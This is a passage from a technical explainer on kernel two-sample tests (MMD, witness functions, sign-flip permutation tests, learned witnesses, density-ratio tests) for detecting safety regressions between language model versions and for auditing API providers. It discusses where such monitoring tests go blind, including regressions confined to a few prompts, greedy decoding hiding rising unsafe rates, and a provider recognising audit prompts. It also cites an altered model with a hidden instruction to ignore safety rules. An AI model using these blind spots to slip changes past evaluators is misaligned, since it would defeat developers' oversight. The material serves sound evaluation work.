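The bandwidth of k controls how broadly g averages across prompts. If it is close to zero, g(xᵢ) is dᵢ/n, and the witness is a list of the changes on individual prompts, including negative flips. If it is very large, every similarity is close to 1 and g is the average change everywhere. Useful bandwidths lie in between, where g averages over similar prompts.

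The 10,000-prompt example, in which the average improved but behavior on 200 themed prompts got much worse, shows why this helps. Suppose the other 9,800 prompts fall into 49 topics of 200, each with three more refusals than before, and, for simplicity, that two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. Then g is 80/10,000, or +0.008, on the theme and −0.0003 on every other topic. The squared MMD is (80² + 49 × 3²)/10,000², and 94% of it comes from the theme, which has only 2% of the prompts. This is the best case because the embedding groups the themed prompts perfectly, and g would have no peak if the embedding scattered them.

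### What the signed score cannot see

The product of scores responds only to a change in the average score near a prompt. Suppose the old version gives every prompt in a region a mildly evasive answer that scores 0.5, while half of the new version's answers there score 0 and the other half score 1. Half of the dᵢ are then −0.5 and half are +0.5, so g is close to zero even though the new version produces many of the worst possible responses.

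A Gaussian kernel on scores can detect this. The witness then depends on the score as well as the prompt, and an analyst can fix the score at 1 and map

(1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) [l(1, uᵢ′) − l(1, uᵢ)]

over the prompts. This map is positive where scores near 1 became more common, whatever happened to the average. The whole statistic, however, now also reacts to changes that nobody would call a regression, such as milder scores becoming more uniform.

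Opposite changes within one bandwidth also cancel out. If the new version starts refusing requests for one dangerous recipe and starts answering requests for another nearby in the embedding, g stays near zero there. A smaller bandwidth separates the two but averages over fewer prompts. Changes in wording or tone that don't affect the score don't affect g at any bandwidth. A judge that scores the new version's responses incorrectly because of their style will also produce false regressions.

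### Swapping the versions within a prompt

The ordinary permutation test pools all 20,000 responses and splits them into two groups at random. This is unsuitable for paired data because both responses to a prompt often land in the same group. Part of the difference between the shuffled groups then comes from their having different prompts, while the real groups always have the same prompts. If the versions usually agree with each other, the differences between shuffled groups will tend to be too large, and real regressions will look like chance.

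The remedy is to shuffle only within prompts:

1. Compute dᵢ for every prompt, and the squared MMD.
2. Toss a fair coin for each prompt. On tails, swap the two versions' responses, which changes the sign of dᵢ.
3. Recompute the squared MMD with the new signs.
4. Repeat 999 times and compute the p-value as in the ordinary test.

The similarities between prompts stay the same, so each repetition only needs new signs. Glaser and colleagues use this procedure with their product kernel, and prove that multiplying each input's terms by random signs is the same as randomly swapping its two outputs. They also prove that the false-positive rate is exactly the chosen level when the two models have the same output distribution for almost every input, provided the test uses a randomised rule for ties and borderline ranks.

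In the example, the sum inside the squared MMD is 80² + 49 × 3², or 6,841. With random signs, the sum would on average equal the number of prompts whose outcome changed in either direction. Based on the refusal counts, that number is between 227 and 737. None of the 999 repetitions would produce a sum close to 6,841, so the p-value would be 0.001, the smallest possible.

Pairing also matters for a plain average. When a test treated the two sets of responses as separate samples, the rise in total refusals had a p-value of about 0.01. A paired sign-flip test on the same totals gives a p-value between about 0.00001, if the refusal outcome changed on only 227 prompts, and 0.015, if it changed on 737. A given difference in totals is stronger evidence when the versions agree on more prompts.

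The null hypothesis is that, for each prompt, the two versions' scores come from the same distribution, so chance alone determines which version gets the worse score. This is narrower than "the new version is no less safe". As with the ordinary test, a rejection may come from an improvement, and only the sign of g shows where the change was for the worse. Two versions with the same average score on every prompt can still violate the null. If the old version always scores 0.1 while the new one scores 0 nine times in ten and 1 the rest of the time, the average of dᵢ is zero but its distribution is not symmetric around zero, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

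When each version has several responses per prompt, the analyst shuffles them within each prompt and keeps the two groups the same size. An analyst who can run the old version many more times can instead draw both samples from it repeatedly and see how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed, as Gao and colleagues did in their simulations.

#### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so in principle it gives the same response to a prompt every time. The null hypothesis that both versions have the same distribution then implies identical responses, so a single difference refutes it without any statistics. The sign-flip test can still be run, but it shows only whether the worsened prompts cluster together, or outnumber the improved ones, more than they would if the signs were random. The analyst can extend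 a positive result to other prompts of the same kinds only by assuming that the tested prompts are a fair sample of them.

Greedy decoding can also hide the regression itself. Suppose the first token of a response decides between refusing and complying, and an update lowers the probability of refusal from 99% to 60%. Greedy decoding picks the refusal for both versions, so dᵢ is zero, but under ordinary sampling a user now gets an unsafe response 40% of the time. Gao and colleagues object to greedy audits because such audits check only whether the most probable tokens match.

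### Common prompts and rare ones

A high value of g can mean a large change on a few prompts or a small change on many. The formula splits into two factors:

g(x) = p(x) · r(x)

where p(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) is the density of prompts near x, and r(x) = Σ dᵢ k(x, xᵢ) / Σ k(x, xᵢ) is the average change among them, or local rate.

The witness can be higher for a small change across many prompts than for a large change across a few. Suppose that, in a separate set of 10,000 prompts, the unsafe response rate rises by 3 points on 4,000 prompts about one subject and by 40 points on 200 prompts about another. That makes 120 extra unsafe responses in the large group and 80 in the small one. If both groups are equally tight in the embedding (with similarities of 1 within a group and 0 between groups, as before), the witness is 0.012 on the large group and 0.008 on the small one, so an analyst who read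 only the highest peak would report the 3-point change. In practice, the large group is likely to be more spread out. The order reverses if the typical similarity to its centre is less than two-thirds of that in the small group, so the ranking may depend on how the embedding arranges the prompts.

Whether the weighting is a fault depends on where the prompts came from. If they are a random sample of real use, g counts extra unsafe responses, so 120 should rank above 80. If they came from several benchmarks, the 4,000 may only reflect which benchmark was largest. Severity also matters to the extent that the unsafe score doesn't capture it.

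Moskvichev and colleagues order the published statistics by how much weight they give to common inputs. Level 2 is the MMD with a product kernel. Level 1 averages the squared local difference over the inputs, as Park and colleagues' test does, and level 0 ignores how common each input is. When the inputs within each group are identical and the groups are unrelated to each other, the formulas reduce to a sum over groups of shareˢ × rate², where s is the level. The table applies this formula to the example.

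| | 4,000 prompts, +3 points | 200 prompts, +40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Witness g | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Local rate | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Contribution at level 2 | 0.000144 | 0.000064 |
| Contribution at level 1 | 0.00036 | 0.0032 |
| Contribution at level 0 | 0.0009 | 0.16 |

The small group contributes less than half as much as the large one at level 2, about nine times as much at level 1, and almost 180 times as much at level 0.

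Moskvichev and colleagues advise a higher level when differences at common inputs matter most, and level 0 when a difference anywhere would be a problem. Their simulations give reasons for caution about level 0, even though it might seem to be what a safety team wants. Level 0 kept its power when the inputs moved to a range where the other levels performed poorly, but as they added dimensions and noise, it lost power fastest and level 2 slowest. In two further simulations that varied the shape of the difference, less smoothing worked better in one and more smoothing in the other. They also propose setting aside part of the data to choose the level. This leaves less data for the test, and in the simulation with many dimensions it did little better than picking a level at random.

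The local rate r(x) is unreliable where prompts are sparse, because it rests on very few of them. An isolated prompt that flips from refusal to compliance has a local rate of 1.00, the worst possible. A map of local rates over 10,000 prompts would contain many such points, most of them noise. Park and colleagues recommend against dividing one estimate by another when the denominator may be small, and suggest reading the two separately. For this test, that means showing g next to the number of prompts it is based on.

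The conditional estimator is a compromise. With products of scores, it becomes Σ βᵢ(x) dᵢ, which is kernel ridge regression (a standard smoothing method) applied to the changes dᵢ. For m identical prompts with no other neighbours and an average change of r, the estimate is m·r/(m + nλ). If nλ is 50, the isolated flip shrinks from 1.00 to 0.02, the group of 200 shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32, and the group of 4,000 stays near 0.03. The small group now ranks first and the isolated prompt last. As λ grows, the estimate approaches g/λ and the large group eventually ranks first again, so choosing λ partly means deciding how much common prompts should count.

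An estimate of the local rate still needs a margin of error before anyone can call a region worse. In *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) turn confidence bounds for kernel ridge regression into a test that marks the inputs where two averages differ, which is closer to what a release team needs than a single p-value. Because the theoretical bounds tend to be too cautious and depend on quantities that are unknown in practice, the researchers use a resampling heuristic instead. They also point out that any useful test of this kind must assume something about how smoothly behaviour varies, because it makes claims about inputs that nobody tried. Where the test set has no prompts, whether the new version looks safe depends entirely on that assumption.

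## How can the test find a change confined to a few prompts?

The squared MMD sums evidence over the whole prompt set, so a regression on a handful of prompts has to stand out against random changes everywhere else. Suppose an update changes a model's behaviour only on one theme of 20 prompts, where eight responses go from safe to unsafe and none improve. In each of 50 other topics, ten outcomes change by chance. If the embedding groups the topics perfectly, the theme adds 8², or 64, to the sum inside the squared MMD. If every change were equally likely to be an improvement or a regression, the whole sum would average 508 with a standard deviation of about 95, so the theme's 64 would be too small to stand out.

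A sign test on the theme alone would give a very different answer from the same data, because it leaves out the noise from the other 50 topics. If each of the eight comparisons were equally likely to favor either version, all eight would come out worse for the new version once in 256 times, a p-value of 0.004. However, the analyst has to know which theme to test.

### Why the squared MMD is weak against small changes

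A kernel works much like a set of histogram bins, according to Cheng, Cloninger and Coifman (2017), in *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels*, and the size of the bins involves the same trade-off as the bandwidth. The mathematics shows which differences suffer most. A kernel can be written as a weighted sum of patterns, k(x, y) = Σⱼ aⱼ ψⱼ(x) ψⱼ(y), and the squared MMD is then

MMD² = Σⱼ aⱼ (average of ψⱼ over the new data − average of ψⱼ over the old data)²

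A Gaussian kernel gives broad patterns large weights, and the weights fall quickly as the patterns get finer. A change in one small region consists mostly of fine patterns, so it adds little to the test statistic even when it is severe.

Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to stretch each bin to fit the local shape of the data. They tested it on two samples of 2,000 points, drawn from nearly identical arcs. When parts of the arcs were 0.01 apart, the stretched kernel separated real from shuffled data much more clearly than a round one. This gain depends on the data lying near a low-dimensional curve or surface. A stretched kernel is also not necessarily characteristic, so it may miss other differences altogether.

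Ribero (2026) notes in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that a traditional MMD test might completely overlook a change if the model produces an odd output only when prompted in one exact way and otherwise behaves as before.

### Why power falls in high dimensions

Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. If points have 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates, the squared distance between two points averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of only 89. If the bandwidth is the median distance, nearly all similarities lie between 0.58 and 0.63, so the kernel barely distinguishes a near neighbour from a distant one.

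Over such a narrow range, the Gaussian kernel is almost linear in squared distance, and average squared distances depend only on the means and total variances of the data. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Gao and Shao, 2021) describes earlier results showing that when the dimension far exceeds the sample size, MMD permutation tests mainly detect differences in the coordinates' means and in the sum of their variances. If every coordinate has the same distribution in both samples, the tests can miss a difference in how the coordinates depend on each other.

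The witness for worsening, g, has the same problem. It adds up the score changes dᵢ near a prompt, so when all similarities are nearly equal, it is close to the same multiple of the average change at every prompt, as with a very large bandwidth.

Text embeddings should behave better than this example, because their coordinates are related and prompts on the same theme tend to be closer together than prompts paired at random. Gao and Shao also prove that a rescaled MMD test can detect differences in covariances and finer features when the dimension is only moderately high. A set of 10,000 prompts in 1,000 dimensions is not the extreme case, but a region of 200 prompts in the same space has five times as many dimensions as prompts.

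### Why the search and the test need separate data

An analyst can find the highest peak of the witness function and test the change there, but the result is unreliable if both steps use the same data. Suppose that an update changes nothing, and that ten prompts in each of 50 topics change their outcome by chance. A sign test on one topic is significant at 0.05 when at least nine of the ten changes are for the worse, which happens about 1% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 50 topics reaches significance is 42%, and an analyst who picks the worst topic and tests only that one has the same 42% chance of a false alarm.

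If the model's behavior has not changed, the topic that looked worst is as likely to show an improvement as a decline in fresh data, so the false-positive rate returns to about 1%. *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues, 2016) therefore splits the data into a tuning half and a testing half. Under the null hypothesis, the location chosen from the tuning half tells the analyst nothing about the testing half. Fresh data also give a fairer estimate of the size of the change, because the largest difference found in a search is usually partly due to chance.

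When comparing two versions of a language model, the data should be split by prompt, so that both responses to a prompt stay in the same half. Splitting weakens the test most when the regression is small. If the theme's eight worsened prompts divide evenly, the testing half has four, and four out of four gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The analyst can avoid this loss by repeating the entire search in every shuffle and comparing the strongest result in the real data with the strongest result from each shuffle. This accounts for the search without setting any data aside. Alternatively, the analyst can have the language model answer the same prompts again, then use the first set of responses to choose a location and the second, independent set to test it. This second method keeps all the prompts in both steps, but it does not work with greedy decoding and does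 not remove the judge's consistent errors.

### Optimised test locations

Jitkrittum and colleagues compare the two samples at a small number of test locations, J, instead of everywhere. For the i-th pair of items, one from each version, and a location vⱼ, they compute the difference in similarity

zᵢⱼ = k(new item i, vⱼ) − k(old item i, vⱼ)

The average of these differences over all pairs is the witness function at vⱼ. If z̄ is the list of J averages and S is the covariance matrix of the differences, the test statistic is

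T = n · z̄ᵀ S⁻¹ z̄

With one location, this is n·w(v)²/s², where s² is the variance of the differences. The statistic is therefore large where the witness is large compared with its noise. The test has five steps:

1. Divide the data into a tuning half and a testing half.
2. Fix the number of locations.
3. On the tuning half, adjust the locations and the bandwidth by gradient ascent, a method of repeated small improvements, to make T as large as possible.
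4. Compute T on the testing half with those locations and that bandwidth.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with J degrees of freedom, which is 6.6 for one location and a false-positive rate of 0.01.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, in large samples, a lower bound on the test's power rises with the true value of T, so step 3 maximises T. They add a small constant to the diagonal of S to keep its inverse stable. Placing one location close to another adds almost nothing to T, so the search tends to spread them out.

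A peak of the witness is not always the most powerful place to test, because its height does not account for noise. In the earlier example, unsafe responses rose by 3 points on 4,000 prompts about one subject and by 40 points on 200 prompts about another, and the witness was higher on the large group. Suppose that 520 prompts got worse and 400 improved in the large group, while 84 got worse and four improved in the small group. If we use dᵢk(v, xᵢ) as the differences, T is about 16 for the large group and 73 for the small one. T is higher for the small group because the changes in the large group mostly cancel out.

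#### Results on research papers

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the method on papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference. They sorted papers by title into Bayesian inference, deep learning, learning theory and neuroscience, and represented each paper by how often each of 2,000 randomly chosen words appeared in it. The tests used one location and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which each test reported a difference. The random location came from a normal distribution, and the MMD test compared all pairs of papers.

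| Categories compared | Papers per sample | Optimised location | Random location | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes and Bayes (no difference) | 215 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Bayes and deep learning | 216 | 0.954 | 0.034 | 0.906 |
| Bayes and learning theory | 138 | 0.990 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Bayes and neuroscience | 394 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.952 |
| Learning theory and deep learning | 149 | 0.956 | 0.052 | 0.876 |
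| Learning theory and neuroscience | 146 | 0.960 | 0.572 | 1.000 |

Optimising the location raised power substantially, most of all in the comparison of Bayes with deep learning, where it rose from 0.034 to 0.954. The advantage over MMD was much smaller, with the optimised location giving higher power in three of the five real comparisons and lower power in the other two. The bandwidth for every test was chosen on the tuning half, so the comparison is fair.

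Optimisation also helped in high dimensions. When two normal distributions differed in the mean of one coordinate, and each sample had 10,000 test items, the test with five optimised locations kept a power of 1.0 at every dimension tried. With random locations, its power fell steadily as dimensions were added.

These are differences between whole fields of research or whole distributions, so they do not show how well the method finds a change in 0.2% of the data. An artificial problem with a grid of small clusters is closer to that case, because the two samples differed only on the scale of a single cluster. Random locations could perform poorly there, and optimising them helped considerably. But a related test that compares the samples by frequency, as one would compare the pitches in two sounds, did much better than the optimised locations, because the same small difference repeated across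 the grid. A regression that recurs in many topics, such as one triggered by a bedtime-story style, could likewise need many locations to detect.

### Learning the witness function

Kübler and colleagues use the tuning half to learn an entire witness function, h, rather than a few locations. On the testing half, they compare the average of h over the new data with its average over the old. They then shuffle the values of h to get a p-value, without relearning the function for each shuffle.

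They choose h to maximise its signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR(h) = (average of h over new − average of h over old) / σ(h)

Here σ(h) measures how much h varies within each version's data. At a false-positive rate of 0.05, the power in large samples is approximately Φ(√N · SNR − 1.645), where N is the number of test items from both versions together and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an SNR of 0.1, 1,000 test items give a power of 94%, and 500 give 72%. Setting half the data aside therefore reduces power substantially unless learning improves the witness enough to make up for it.

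Kübler and colleagues compared the tests on artificial clusters. With 100 items per sample and a suitable kernel fixed in advance, tests that used all the data for both steps were more powerful than the learned witness. When the bandwidth had to be chosen from ten options, the learned witness usually beat an MMD test that used the tuning half only to choose its kernel. They generally recommend splitting the data evenly between tuning and testing, although slightly more tuning data helped when the kernel also had to be chosen.

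For functions in a kernel's space, the best witness has a formula:

h = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μQ − μP)

The function h is the ordinary witness corrected for Σ, the covariance of the data, so that directions with a lot of random variation count less. The positive number λ limits the correction, and as λ grows, h approaches the ordinary witness apart from its scale.

#### Classifiers as witness functions

There is an easier way to find the best witness. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, label items from one sample 1 and items from the other 0, then train a model to predict the label. They prove that minimising the squared error of the predictions also maximises the signal-to-noise ratio. For samples of equal size, the best witness is

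h(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where q and p are the densities of the new and old data. This is the probability that an item at x came from the new version, so standard software for predicting probabilities can learn the witness.

Classifier two-sample tests use the same idea in a cruder form. They train a classifier to tell the samples apart and check whether its accuracy on held-out data is better than chance. The classifier acts as a witness function that can only be 0 or 1, and when the two samples are the same size, its accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between its average values on them. Rounding a probability to 0 or 1 discards information, which matters most when the change is confined to a small region.

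Suppose that one kind of response makes up 1% of the old version's output and 3% of the new version's, and that the two versions' other responses are indistinguishable. Each version supplies 1,000 test items. A good probability witness is 0.75 for that kind of response and about 0.5 for everything else, so its averages for the two versions differ by about 3.2 standard errors. A classifier that must label each response "old" or "new" is usually right about that kind of response, but its labels for everything else are no better than guesses. If half of those labels are "new", the difference is about 0.45 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from chance.

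In the AutoML experiments, Kübler and colleagues altered two collections of images in 33 ways each. With 500 items per sample before splitting, a test using a classifier's probabilities had an average power of 0.61. Reducing the same probabilities to yes or no lowered the average power to 0.51. With 10,000 items, the two versions were nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.86.

The experiments also show that detection depends heavily on how the data are represented. One alteration removed images of a single class, which resembles a change confined to one kind of prompt. With 100 items, a witness trained on the output of an existing image classifier detected this alteration 77% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on raw pixels. But faint noise in the images barely changed the classifier's output. Even with 10,000 items, the witness trained on that output detected the noise in 3% of trials,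 while the raw-pixel witness detected it in 80%. Embeddings of prompts can likewise make some changes easier to detect and others harder.

#### Learning where behaviour got worse

The analyst can learn a function h of the prompt that predicts the change in unsafe score, dᵢ, rather than train a classifier on the two versions' responses, which would mostly learn their styles. These papers did not try this, but the signal-to-noise argument still applies. The best h(x) is the average change near x divided by the average squared change there. On the testing half, the statistic is the average of h(xᵢ)dᵢ, and the sign-flip test gives its p-value.

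When scores are 0 or 1, the average squared change is the share of prompts whose outcome changed. In the example with two subjects, h would be 0.03/0.23, or 0.13, on the large group and 0.40/0.44, or 0.91, on the small one. Setting h to zero wherever it is negative turns this into a one-sided test of whether the prompts predicted to get worse did get worse.

### Witnesses based on density ratios

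The ordinary witness depends on the difference between two densities, so it tends to favour changes in common behaviour. Suppose one kind of response rises from 40% to 42% of the output and another rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. The first has the larger difference, even though it is only 1.05 times as common as before and the second is 50 times as common.

Cheng and Cloninger use a witness of this kind in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019). They train a neural network to distinguish the two samples and use its logit, the logarithm of the odds it assigns to a point coming from one sample rather than the other. The logit estimates the logarithm of the density ratio.

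Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, generalise this approach. An f-divergence measures how far two distributions differ by averaging a convex function f of their density ratio, r(x) = q(x)/p(x):

D = Σ p(x) f(r(x)), with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data

The corresponding witness is the derivative f′(r), which is 1 + log r for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and 2(r − 1) for the chi-squared divergence. Ribero and colleagues estimate r with a kernel on part of the data, evaluate the witness on the rest and use permutations to get a p-value. They repeat the calculation for several bandwidths and amounts of smoothing in every permutation, so the choice of settings does not raise the false-positive rate.

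#### The hockey-stick witness

The hockey-stick divergence uses the function f(r) = max(r − γ, 0), which is flat up to γ and then rises. Its witness is 1 where the new data are at least γ times as dense as the old and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 2, it marks the kinds of response that have become at least twice as common. A kind that rises from 1% to 3% contributes 0.03 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the divergence, while one that rises from 40% to 42% contributes nothing.

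This looks well suited to a release test, since the developer could decide in advance how large an increase to tolerate. However, shuffling the labels gives an exact guarantee on the false alarm rate only when the two distributions are identical, so it does not by itself limit false alarms when they differ by less than the tolerated amount.

The measure is already useful in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a program's output. Ribero and colleagues tested six programs that break their privacy guarantees. With 500 samples, their hockey-stick test caught two of them in at least 97% of trials and a third in 79%, but the other three in less than 10%. The detection rate of an existing hockey-stick tester exceeded 8% for only one of the six.

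#### No test wins everywhere

Ribero and colleagues compared their tests on a particle physics problem in which a small bump sits on a smoothly falling energy spectrum. The next table shows the share of 100 trials in which each test detected the bump, with 5,000 items per sample and a false-positive rate of 0.023. KALE is a smoothed version of the KL test, and DrMMD is a smoothed version of the chi-squared test.

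| Bump's share of the data | Position | Width | MMD | KALE | DrMMD | Hockey-stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.9% | 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.6% | 4.0 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.5% | 6.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 0.35% | 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

MMD was the best test for the largest bump but did little better than chance on the others. The smallest bump adds about 17 items to a stretch of the spectrum that would normally contain about four. Anyone who knew where to look would see it easily, but MMD detected it in 3% of trials and KALE in 33%. The hockey-stick test was no better than MMD on the four smaller bumps, and Ribero and colleagues do not recommend it for general two-sample testing.

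Other methods did better on other problems. MMD was best at detecting smooth ripples in a uniform distribution. DrMMD was best at detecting a narrow bump of varying size with 1,000 items per sample, while KALE stopped improving as the bump grew. In a ten-dimensional problem where MMD and DrMMD detected every difference, KALE detected between none and half of them. KALE's success with small bumps in one dimension is therefore weak evidence that it would work on embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

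Ribero and colleagues also combine the tests into one, with a correction for running several. On the uniform distributions, only MMD did better than the combined test. The combined test is a sensible choice when the analyst can't guess what form a regression will take, but it can't detect a change that all its component tests miss.

### When every test finds a difference

A more powerful test will also detect more changes that are harmless. The ten-dimensional problem came from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Ribero and colleagues trained a small image classifier and then tried to remove the influence of ten images. Researchers usually judge success by comparing the result with a model retrained from scratch without those images.

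They compared that standard with two other models that had never seen the ten images, one retrained with a different batch size and one retrained for half as long. MMD detected a difference in every trial, which was statistically correct, but neither model had anything to forget. The hockey-stick test with a tolerance of about 10% (γ = 1.105) still flagged these two harmless models in 40% and 100% of trials. It flagged two of the unlearning methods, both of which later failed a better test, in only 10%.

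The better test uses three samples to check whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original, and reports a failure only if it is closer to the original. This relative test passed both harmless models in every trial and failed three of the four unlearning methods every time. The methods tested were simplified versions, so these results are only weak evidence of how the methods rank in practice.

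A developer could use the same idea to test whether a new version is closer to the old one or to a model known to be unsafe. But a new version that had become dangerous on 2% of prompts would still be closer to the old one overall, and would pass. The developer would have to compare the models separately in each region of prompts to find a local regression.

### The most powerful location may not be the most harmful

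The methods of Jitkrittum and colleagues and of Kübler and colleagues look for a difference that is large relative to its noise. Neither objective includes a term for harm, and the experiments used data on research papers, faces, images and particles, for which harm had no meaning.

The region where the test has the most power can easily differ from the region with the largest average change. Suppose one region has 100 prompts on which the unsafe score rises by about 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The average change is then ten standard errors above zero. In another region of 100 prompts, three responses go from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same. The average change there is larger, at 0.03, but only 1.8 standard errors above zero. A search that maximizes power would choose the first region, where answers are only slightly worse, even if the three unsafe responses in the second gave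 instructions for making a weapon.

Weighting the scores by severity does not fix this. If the analyst multiplies every change in the second region by ten, the average and its standard error both grow tenfold, so the region is still 1.8 standard errors above zero. Power can suggest where to look, but the analyst has to rank the candidates by harm separately, based on how many responses got worse, how badly, and how often people send such prompts. For changes as rare as the three responses, the quickest check may be to run both versions many more times on those prompts.

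## What have such tests shown on language models?

Researchers have used kernel tests on language models mostly to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. These audits show that the tests can detect small changes at low cost. The audits are much weaker evidence about safety, because almost any change to a model can trigger the tests.

### Which model is this company serving?

Many developers use open models such as Meta's Llama through an API, a service that runs the model on another company's computers. That company may cut costs by quantising the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision. It may also fine-tune the model or add a hidden statistical watermark to its text, and users see only the responses. Gao and colleagues, whose test compares responses only within the same prompt, chose a very simple kernel for this problem. It counts the positions at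 which two responses have the same token:

l(y, y′) = number of positions j where yⱼ = yⱼ′

This kernel is not characteristic, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "Yes, sir" half the time and "No, madam" the other half, while a second model splits its answers evenly between "Yes, madam" and "No, sir". The kernel cannot distinguish these models. A kernel that counts only identical responses is characteristic, but it needs far more data because two long responses are almost never identical.

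In the main experiment, five open models continued short extracts from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. Each test used 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt from each version. Across the quantised and watermarked versions, the median power was 77.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.05, but power varied widely between models. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test reported a difference from the full-precision model, for four of the models.

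| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The test was much worse at detecting 16-bit versions. Using more responses improved detection only slowly, although other tests eventually detected the same change every time. The 16-bit versions therefore behaved differently, but mostly in ways that this kernel barely picks up. Missing this change hardly matters for an audit, since 16-bit precision is common practice, but a safety test with the same weakness could miss a harmful change.

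Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies used to offer four Llama models in July and August 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its responses differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the model. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These results apply only to that summer, and one of the nine companies, Anyscale, withdrew its endpoints during data collection.

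### A rank-based test and a missing space

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, object that MMD audits depend on special sets of prompts, which a dishonest company could recognise and send to the genuine model. Their alternative needs only one response per prompt from the company, so an auditor can use ordinary user questions:

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the API once.
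2. Draw 100 responses to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model.
3. Score every response by how unlikely its tokens are according to the trusted copy.
4. Find where the API's response ranks among the 100 trusted ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Test whether the ranks are spread evenly over that scale, as they should be if the two models are the same.

To compare the tests, Zhu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the API's responses with those of an altered model and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%. When the alteration was a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, the rank test had an average power of 0.86 to 0.90, and MMD had 0.75 to 0.82. Against 4-bit versions, the rank test had 0.39 to 0.64, and MMD had 0.21 to 0.63. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral.

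The comparison gives the rank test some advantage. Both tests made 100 calls to the API, but the rank test also had 10,000 responses from the trusted copy. The MMD test used only ten prompts, compared with 25 in the original study.

Even the best of these tests, with an average power of 0.89, could easily miss a change on 2% of prompts, including one as drastic as switching off the safety rules. A test would have that average power if it detected nothing until 11% of responses came from the altered model and always detected the change above that share.

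Zhu and colleagues also tested four live endpoints. Both methods flagged Llama at the providers Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials, and neither reliably flagged Gemma at Nebius. Their results differed for Mistral at Hugging Face, which MMD flagged in every trial and the rank test flagged in 19%. The service omitted the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one place. When the researchers put the space back, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

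A developer comparing two versions of its own model need not worry about a dishonest company, but it can still run into problems like the missing space. When a kernel compares text position by position, a harmless format change can outweigh other differences between the versions.

Later evidence that models change under the same name is more limited. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated a small experiment on the same dated GPT-4o endpoint in May and June 2026. An effect appeared in all eight May runs and in none of the eight June runs. The paper infers an unannounced update, but this is a single case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites another 2026 study, which tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and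 helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Most updates will trigger a test for any change

One of Gao and colleagues' experiments matters more for release testing than the audit. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 coding examples, using a low learning rate so that each step changed the model only slightly. They ran the test on the usual Wikipedia extracts, which were unrelated to code. After one pass through the examples (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time.

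If so little training on one subject measurably changes the responses on another, a test for any change will detect one after most real updates. An outside auditor may find this useful for checking whether the company changed the model. The developer already knows that, and would release almost nothing if it blocked every version in which the test detected a change.

A developer also cannot tell from a rejection whether the training was harmful. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful answers, then tested them on ordinary user prompts. The rank test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the examples.

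The size of the MMD is also a poor guide to how much worse a model has become. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of models with the difference in their accuracy on the HumanEval programming problems, and the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that difference. For example, one copy of Llama-3.1 8B wrote incorrect code while another produced nonsense, so the MMD between them was large although their accuracy was about equally low.

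Even the settings used to generate text can produce a large difference. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt-by-prompt MMD on response embeddings to identify which of 115 models is behind an API. With four responses to each of 20 prompts, the closest match was correct 81.3% of the time. Comparing only the average embedding for each prompt identified the correct model 80.4% of the time, so the Gaussian kernel's sensitivity to the rest of the distribution added little here.

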